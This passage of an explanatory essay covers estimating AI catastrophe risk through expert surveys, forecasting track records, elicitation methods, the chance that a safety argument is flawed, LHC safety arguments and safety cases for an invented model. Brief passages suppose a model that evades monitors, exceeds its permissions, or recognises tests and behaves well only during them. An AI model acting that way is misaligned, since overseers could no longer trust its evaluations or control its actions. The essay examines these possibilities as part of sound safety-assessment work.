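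METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The programmers' optimism may therefore have been more accurate in 2026 than in 2025, but it had become harder to check.

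METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work, and published the results in May. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for jobs that it does quickly but that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR suspects that Anthropic staff answering the company's surveys have also reported something closer to speed than to value, which would exaggerate AI's effect on research progress.

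The survey gave some reasons to doubt even the lower figures. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. METR still thinks such surveys are worth running inside AI companies, if they define value carefully and ask managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more grounded view than individual staff.

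### Forecasts of AI progress

A more direct test is to compare forecasts with what later happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

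Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI systems achieved on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

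The institute's later panel made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the forecast was too low, but by less than the percentages suggest.

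People who expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 forecasts for that year, mostly from readers of an AI newsletter and its social media account. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the score on a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a set of cybersecurity challenges they expected 62%, and the result was 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, about half of the actual $30.4 billion.

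In biology, experts have erred in both directions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Participants expected AI to reach this level around 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched such a team within months of the survey.

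A later trial measured whether language models helped people do the physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with a model to succeed at three core laboratory tasks, and 5% did. Forecasters expected 12% of those with only the internet to succeed, and 7% did. Superforecasters predicted these results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology, whereas experts had been less wrong than superforecasters about AI in the 2022 tournament.

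The evidence is still thin, but it suggests that AI has more often passed tests sooner than experts expected, and that experts have more often overestimated how much such abilities help people in practice. The revenue forecast is an exception to this pattern. Both errors could affect a survey that asks whether a model will be able to do a researcher's job in three months. Staff who overestimate how useful the model is now will think it is closer to that threshold than it is, and staff who underestimate the next three months of progress will think it is further away. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the developer cannot correct the answers by a fixed factor.

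### Procedures for asking experts

Structured elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect and combine expert probabilities, in the hope of reducing known biases. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed one such procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s, and MIT used it for its survey of AI risks. Experts give reasons for their answers but stay anonymous, which stops them from deferring to whoever is most senior. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and can revise their own. But they can move towards the middle without having learned anything, so close agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than close agreement in the first.

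The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, relies on a discussion led by a facilitator. The experts first read the same summary of the evidence and practise on unrelated questions. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of the unknown quantity, a median, and usually quartiles. The facilitator turns these numbers into curves and shows them to the group, and the experts explain their differences. Finally, they agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. The discussion makes the experts confront each other's reasons, but it gives a skilled facilitator or a forceful expert a lot of influence over the result.

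The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts discuss a question without requiring them to agree. To estimate a probability, each expert investigates the question and privately records the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group then sees everyone's answers, without names, and discusses the evidence. Each expert privately answers again, and the organiser averages these second answers. The organiser can also compare the two rounds to see how much, if at all, each expert's answers changed after the discussion.

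Roger Cooke's classical model measures how good the experts are, which none of these procedures does as described. It adds test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a median and a high value, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. If her estimates are well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall below her low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value.

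Let *N* be the number of test questions, *p*ᵢ these four expected shares and *s*ᵢ the shares that the expert actually gets. The model calculates

*R* = 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *R* at least this large by luck, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. In an invented example, three of the specialists answer 20 test questions, such as how many hours a skilled engineer took to finish a certain task.

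| | Below lowest | Lowest to median | Median to highest | Above highest | *R* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16.4 | 0.0009 |
| Expert C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

Expert B is badly overconfident, because nine of the 20 true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only about two should have. Expert C's ranges contained all 20 true values, which suggests that the ranges may be too wide, but 20 questions are too few to be sure.

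A well-calibrated expert can still be useless if her ranges are very wide, so the model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off, here 0.05. If the information scores are 1.2 for A, 2.4 for B and 0.6 for C, then A has 84% of the total weight and C has 16%. B has no weight, despite giving the most precise answers, because her calibration score is below the cut-off.

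### Does weighting by performance work?

Early evidence for the model was partly circular, because its developers judged the weighted combination on the same test questions that had set the weights. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and scored the combination on the omitted question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke replied that this method was unfair to his model. Leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and the test then scores the combination on that question.

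In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test. They used 80% of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combined judgements. On calibration and information together, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would rarely happen by chance. But it was less well calibrated, and scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower. That tradeoff suits many decisions but is less attractive for a safety claim, where the main worry is that the true value lies outside every expert's range.

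Performance weighting also assumes that people who do well on the test questions will do well on the real one. The 2022 tournament does little to test this assumption for catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and people's views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would not have clearly favoured either high or low estimates. Simple averaging has a better record on ordinary questions. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not beat an algorithm that extended existing trends.

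Strigini's more basic objection to combining opinions by formula is that the result keeps any bias all the experts share. He would rather have them criticise one another's evidence and reasoning, with a statistician's help, and cites the advice "Weigh evidence, not experts!" A developer can use both methods by scoring the experts first and then having them debate the evidence.

### A sound survey about a capability threshold

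The developer in the invented example might want to ask its 16 specialists whether the new model will soon be able to replace a junior researcher. Its survey should define an event that somebody can later check, such as the model completing at least half of a fixed list of research projects without human help by a given date. Health experts answered a question of this kind in October 2005. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, they gave the probability that the H5N1 flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years, meaning through at least two generations of infection.

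Neutral wording means not revealing in the title or introduction which safeguards depend on the answers, and asking respondents for their own probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers found that it misdescribed answers to a question that instead asked panellists to predict the panel's later verdict. Question order also matters, because an early number can anchor later answers.

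Respondents should be able to write any probability, including one in 10,000 or less. Asking "in how many of 1,000 similar cases would this happen?" may help people who find single-event probabilities unnatural. Asking the same question in two forms exposes some careless answers, as METR found in its usage survey. Before answering, each person should list reasons they might be wrong. Strigini reports that this partly remedies overconfidence.

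The organiser should store everyone's private answers before any discussion. If some answers need clarifying, the organiser should question all 16 people, or a random selection, and publish their answers from before and after the follow-up. In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic instead followed up only the worrying answers. The developer should also report how many people it invited and how it chose them.

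About 20 test questions would give a rough check on calibration. They might cover how the model scored on unpublished tests, how often staff had to rewrite its code last month, or how long new employees spent on certain projects. Some should concern changes over three months, because people who judge the present well may still be poor at forecasting. The developer should also check whether the specialists do better than a simple extension of past trends.

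Reporting every answer matters because an average can hide a dissenter or exaggerate their weight. If 15 specialists put the chance at 0.1% and the sixteenth puts it at 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.3%. The sixteenth specialist's answer makes up 93% of that mean, so the decision depends on whether she knows something the others don't, and readers need her reasons. Some disagreement is normal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

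Finally, the developer should name a date and an independent judge for checking the answers, and should keep asking the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does this. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that repeated a question from the panel's first round in summer 2025. After several models, the developer would have a record of how often its specialists had called something "unlikely" that then happened.

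### When the danger has never occurred

Neutral wording, free choice of probability, private answers and reported dissent remove avoidable distortions just as well when the danger has never occurred. But they don't show how accurate the remaining judgement is, and the test questions and later checks meant to measure that accuracy fail for such a danger.

Strigini imagines a safety expert who, over a career, has judged that each of 20 products had a very small chance of causing an accident in the next 50 years. None has caused one. Like the shuttle's 24 safe returns, this record is weak evidence. Even if all 50 years had passed, a record with no accidents would be only 1.2 times as likely if the risk per product were one in a million as it would be if the risk were one in 100.

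More test questions help test moderately small probabilities. If a specialist gives 50 different events a 1% chance each and none happens, that outcome is about eight times as likely if her 1% is right as if the true rate is 5%. To show with 95% confidence that events she calls one-in-a-million are that rare, the developer would need about three million comparable cases with no occurrences.

The threshold is easier to check than the catastrophe, because a few months of use will usually show whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. The developer can also test its specialists' forecasts of more frequent events that might precede a catastrophe, such as how often the model evades a monitor or exceeds its permissions. Accurate forecasts would be evidence that the specialists understand the model, but their estimate for the catastrophe would still depend on an argument about how such events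 lead to it.

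## How low a risk can an argument support if the argument itself may be wrong?

When nobody has seen a disaster happen, any estimate of its probability comes from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, say it would be naive to adopt that figure. The figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed.

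### Adding the chance of a mistake

An argument is either sound or flawed, so the overall probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

The vertical bar means "given that". In an example from Ord and colleagues, the argument gives a figure of one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of harm is one in a thousand. The total is

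10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. In a billion cases like this one, a million arguments would be flawed, and harm would follow in about 1,000 of those cases. It would follow in only one of the 999 million cases with a sound argument. If the report had said one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

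A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(harm | argument flawed) should be the probability of harm we would have assigned without the argument. It may be very small for a new toaster and much larger for a new pathogen.

Doubt about an argument tends to raise the estimated risk when that estimate is very low. If a report's estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure we might put in its place is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, doubt could just as well lower the estimate. The correction hardly matters for common risks anyway, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

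### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. All three must be good enough for the purpose, so

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

An argument's theory, model and calculation can each fail without the others. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman. NASA lost a Mars orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

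Ord and colleagues first use retractions to estimate roughly how often papers contain serious errors. About six in 100,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the answer. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription.

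These figures apply only loosely to safety arguments. A rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and a report on a possible catastrophe gets more checking than most papers. But many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

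### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

An unusually well-documented example comes from particle physics. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, smashes protons together. Before the collider started in 2008, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

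CERN's main reply was an argument by analogy. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed, and some of these collisions are more energetic than the LHC's. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated how many are at least as energetic in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the report of CERN's safety assessment group. A cosmic ray needs an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth per second, which adds up to more than 3 × 10²² collisions over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age of 4.5 billion years. The LHC's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions each, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV* (2008) found about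 600,000 times as many collisions on Earth as in ten years at the LHC. The two estimates differ partly because they count different numbers of detectors, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

But the analogy could fail because particles created by a cosmic ray keep moving at high speed and may fly straight through the Earth, while some of those created by two beams meeting head-on would be slow enough for the Earth to capture. The Earth's survival through a huge number of cosmic-ray collisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

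Ellis and colleagues looked for precedents in which this difference would not matter. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if it started fast, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are not a threat. A neutral black hole might pass through the Earth, but it would stop inside a white dwarf or neutron star, which is far denser. Black holes that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers still see these stars. In the remaining scenarios, the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years.

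This is a much better argument by analogy than "the Earth still exists", because it rests on a mechanism, accounts for the difference that could defeat it, and uses cases where the mechanism would still work. It also doesn't depend on the theory that black holes evaporate, which most physicists accept but no experiment has confirmed. Ord and colleagues praise an underlying paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for arguing in three layers, all of which would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. First, black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and those created by cosmic rays should stop inside the Earth. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the dense stars still rule out rapid growth.

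Ellis and colleagues' argument about strangelets relied partly on a model in which heavy-ion collisions behave like a very hot furnace, where strangelets are about as likely to form as ice cubes. They noted that the first thousand such collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial test of the model, which is an earlier check on an assumption than most safety arguments allow.

### The collider arguments that failed

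Earlier safety arguments give some reason for caution. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the US started in about 2000, one influential analysis concluded, in around 30 steps, that the risk from strangelets was less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated limit.

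RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning behind its safety report. The Earth's survival cannot by itself show that such collisions are safe, because even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, every observer would live on one that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year. So experts had relied for years on a flawed argument, though its conclusion still held after the correction. The episode suggests that P(flawed) was larger than the experts thought, but it gives no reason to think that P(harm | flawed) was large.

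The arguments about black holes changed too. The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. In 2003, a CERN group answered that any black holes would evaporate. A pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it the next year, and by 2008 CERN was relying mainly on arguments based on cosmic rays and dense stars. Johnson thinks this pattern could be a sign that researchers were aiming for a particular result. Honest correction would produce the same pattern, and Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate. Either way, confident experts twice gave reasons that they or their successors later thought insufficient.

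Confidence in the LHC's safety did not fall as the reasons for it changed. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, who relied on that paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger". According to Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's work "proof". CERN announced that the full committee had agreed unanimously, and its chief scientific officer said the LHC was "perfectly safe". None of these steps after Giddings and Mangano's paper added a new observation. The report by Ellis and colleagues lists four of its five authors as working in CERN's theory division.

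Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to find the LHC's risk acceptable, without claiming that the LHC was dangerous. Suppose the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume that without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

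There may be a strong case for a figure below 0.15%, since most things physicists do would be harmless even if nobody had written a safety report about them. But someone has to make that case without relying on the argument we are imagining has failed. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the astrophysical analysis for a later proposed collider, about seven times as powerful as the LHC, instead of carrying over the LHC's conclusion. They also included ways nature might make black holes that earlier work had not considered.

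### The same problem in software safety

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and aircraft have reached a similar result from a different starting point. An expert might say only that she is 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask what follows from that claim.

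Her full opinion would be a curve spread over every possible failure rate from 0 to 1, but she has told us only one point on it. Of all the curves that pass through this point, the most pessimistic has 95% of her belief at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 5% at certain failure. With *x* for her doubt and *y* for the claimed rate, the average is the same *x* + *y* − *xy* as for the 16 specialists. Here it is

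0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005 = 0.050095,

or about 5%, nearly all of it from her doubt.

The bound improves quickly once the system runs without failing. A system that was certain to fail would have failed on its first use, so even one success rules out the most pessimistic curve. The new worst case puts her 5% of doubt at whichever failure rate does most damage to the average. That rate must be high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have plausibly passed its tests. If *z* is this rate and the system has completed *n* uses without failure, Bayes' rule gives a bound of

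[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*],

with *z* chosen to make the result as large as possible. The table applies this to the expert's claim.

| Uses without failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.19% |
| 100 | 0.029% |
| 1,000 | 0.012% |

The record must meet the same conditions as for "proven in use" components. Even then, the bound cannot fall below the claimed 0.01% unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults, because she has not said how likely she thinks any better rate is. Bishop and colleagues calculate a case in which an expert is 99% confident in a failure rate of one in 2,000. After 1,000 uses without failure, her bound is still about one in 2,000. If she had also been 90% sure from the start that the system had no faults, it would be about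 one in 31,000. Such a belief can be reasonable for a small program with a simple job, but it is hard to justify for a language model.

For a yearly risk of catastrophe, one "use" is a year. One year without a catastrophe would cut the 16 specialists' worst case, at 90% confidence, from about 10% to about 2.6% if the old model's year counted fully as evidence for the new one. That year helps because it makes near-certain harm implausible, but the developer cannot collect a thousand more years of evidence.

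### Why a claim needs a stated confidence

The emergency shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows the problem with setting a failure limit without stating how confident people must be that it is met. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this strongly enough. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system was more reliable than the case had assumed, and the regulators accepted the revised figure. Later testing supported the revised figure with high confidence. But Bishop and colleagues, some of whom knew the case well, say it was unclear how confident the assessors had been in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be.

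Bloomfield and colleagues tested how experts express such beliefs. They gave 12 experts a presentation about a safety-critical system, answered their questions and let them discuss it. Three doubters gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it belonged in a standard reliability band, between one failure in 1,000 uses and one in 100, or in a better band. But their answers implied an average failure rate of one in 100, the worst rate in that band. A regulator told only the band would have expected a safer system than the experts did.

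The researchers concluded that engineers should heavily discount a claim that rests mainly on expert judgement and on having followed the right procedures. They suggested lowering it by perhaps two bands, a factor of 100. That factor is itself a judgement, but it at least makes the claim depend on the quality of its grounds.

### Objections

Ord and colleagues argue that the lack of certainty in safety arguments does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but they see no plausible way in which it could, so keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Defenders of the LHC used a version of the objection that demanding certainty would forbid everything. One physicist said that quantum mechanics gave the collider a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw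 man, because the critics had described a specific process, based on published physics, that applied to the LHC and not to ordinary activities.

This answer works well for pencils and dragons, but it is less clear what to do about a barely plausible mechanism. Anyone could demand attention by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the worse a possible harm is, the more improbable it must be before we can ignore it. He accepts that the mugging objection is reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that leading researchers give are far from tiny. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one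 in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The formula also applies to inaction, so an assessor should estimate any dangers of delaying a system in the same way.

The bound *x* + *y* − *xy* is the strongest conclusion a listener can draw from a single statement of confidence, but some complain that it is absurdly pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues largely agree, and call it too conservative to be of practical use without evidence from operation. An expert can lower the bound by also limiting how wrong she might be. If the expert who was 95% confident in a risk of one in 10,000 could also show that the true risk was at most 100 times her figure, the worst case would drop from 5% to about 0.06%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option and warn that such a limit is harder to defend, and it would be very hard to defend for an AI system whose abilities nobody has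 fully measured.

The chance of a flaw is a guess, and the chance of harm given a flaw is a worse one. But leaving them out amounts to setting the chance of a flaw at zero, which we know is wrong. Rough figures are often enough. If the reported risk is one in a billion, the conclusion changes little whether the chance of a flaw is one in 500 or one in 2,000. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take reports at face value, the estimate in their first example becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

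An outsider who can't get even rough figures can still look for features of an argument that make flaws more likely. Johnson advises courts to consider whether the assessors have careers at stake, how their organisation treats dissent, and how long and complicated the argument is. Length and complexity matter because an argument with 30 steps gives assessors many more chances to make choices that suit their loyalties than simple arithmetic does.

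### What a second argument adds

The most direct way to reduce the risk from a flawed argument is to add a second argument that does not share the flaw. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the earlier example, where the estimated risk was one in a billion, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from one in a million to about two in a billion.

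Now suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that both arguments rest on the same false assumption. They then fail together at least that often, and the total risk is about one in ten million. The second argument reduces the risk by a factor of ten instead of 500. The chance of a shared false assumption limits how much a second argument can help, as shared errors do with experts.

Engineers call a safety case that supports one claim with two different arguments a two-legged argument. For example, a British defence standard suggested both proving mathematically that software is correct and testing it statistically. Designers have long used differently built backup systems to protect against faults, and Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examine whether using diverse arguments could similarly strengthen safety claims.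 But an informal case for diversity does not establish how much it increases confidence.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of a safety argument that combines two kinds of evidence, or "legs". One leg is a long run of tests without a failure. It depends on the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result is right. The other leg is formal verification against a specification, which is only useful if the specification is right. Even legs this different can fail together, because someone who misunderstands what the software should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle.

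In one reasonably plausible example, adding a second leg to the argument cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than independence would suggest. Littlewood and Wright warn against simple claims such as that two independent legs, each leaving 10% doubt, together leave only 1%.

They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. In a simplified, invented example, 950 of 1,000 programs have a correct specification and a correct oracle. Of these, 95 are perfect, 665 have minor faults but are safe enough, and 190 are unsafe. The other 50 programs have a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, and half of them are unsafe. Testing catches all 190 unsafe programs in the first group, but the 50 pass every check because the checks are wrong. So 810 programs pass the tests, of which 25, or 3%, are unsafe.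 When a proof is also required, the 665 programs with minor faults fail it, leaving the 95 perfect programs and the 50 with a wrong specification. Of these 145 programs, 25 are unsafe, or 17%.

The proof rejects hundreds of good programs for minor faults but none of those with a wrong specification, so a program that passes is more likely to have a wrong specification. This also casts doubt on the tests. The effect depends on the pessimistic assumption that every program with a wrong specification passes the proof. Littlewood and Wright make the same assumption but take no position on whether the effect occurs in real assessments. An assessor can guard against it by having different people write the specification and the oracle.

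The developer in the invented example could add a second argument to the resemblance between its two models, for instance that its safeguards would stop the new model even if it had a dangerous ability. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if every argument the developer relies on is flawed and one in a million otherwise. With the resemblance alone, the risk is about one in 9,900. With two independent arguments, it is about one in 91,000. But both arguments may rely on tests that the new model could recognise and behave well in. If there is a 5% chance that this shared weakness makes both fail, and each still has a 10% chance of failing overall, the risk is about one in 19,000. A third argument that relied on the same tests would not reduce that 5%.

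## What does a safety case add to expert judgement?

The developer in the invented example can discover that its two arguments rely on the same tests only if somebody has written down what each argument relies on, as is done in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. People now also write them for healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

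A safety case starts from a top claim about the system. Subclaims support the top claim, and further subclaims support those, until every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. For each step, the writer explains why the upper claim follows from the lower ones. Readers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence or a step.

### A small case for the invented model

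Suppose the top claim is that the new model, used as planned for a year, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer argues that the model cannot cause one, and supports this with four subclaims. The confidence figures are invented.

| Subclaim | Support | Possible defeater | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed every way the model could cause a catastrophe, and the abilities each would take | A systematic search for hazards; the specialists' judgement | Many copies of the model do together what one copy cannot | 95% |
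| The old model lacked these abilities | Tests; a year without serious harm | It had one of them, but nobody tried to use it | 99% |
| Nothing that changed between the two models supplies any of them | Measured differences; the specialists' judgement | A new scaffold lets the model finish longer tasks | 95% |
| People will use the new model only with tools and permissions that the tests covered | The deployment plan; access controls | A customer connects it to laboratory equipment | 98% |

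If all four subclaims are true, the new model cannot cause a catastrophe in its planned use, so the top claim is true.

Two of the four claims replace "It resembles the last model": one about what the old model could do and one about what has changed since. The specialists' judgement is used as evidence for the claims about the list of dangers and about the changes, rather than as a separate claim that "the experts agree". But specialists who said only "safe" have not told the developer whether they considered the list or the changes. If the developer asks, it may learn that 14 of them compared the two models' test scores and only two thought about new ways of causing harm, in which case only two of its 16 approvals are opinions on whether the list is complete.

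A written safety case also provides a place to record and answer objections. Suppose a reviewer points out that a new scaffold lets the model carry out long laboratory procedures. The developer repeats its tests with that scaffold. If the scores stay low, the objection fails, and the developer records both the objection and the answer in the case for later readers. If the scores rise, the developer has to change the model, the safeguards or the claim.

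### Four views of confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, set out a stricter form of the method. They assess whether a case's argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, how well it stands up to challenge, and how much risk the remaining doubts carry. They had in mind conventional systems such as flight controls, whose workings their makers understand almost completely.

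An argument is logically sound in their sense only if every step is deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. They argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. "The old model did no harm and the new one resembles it, so the new one will do no harm" is a step of this kind. Looking for its missing subclaims leads people to ask what kept the old model harmless and whether that still holds, as Bartha's conditions for analogies also do. The conclusion is still only as certain as the subclaims, but people can now examine each subclaim separately.

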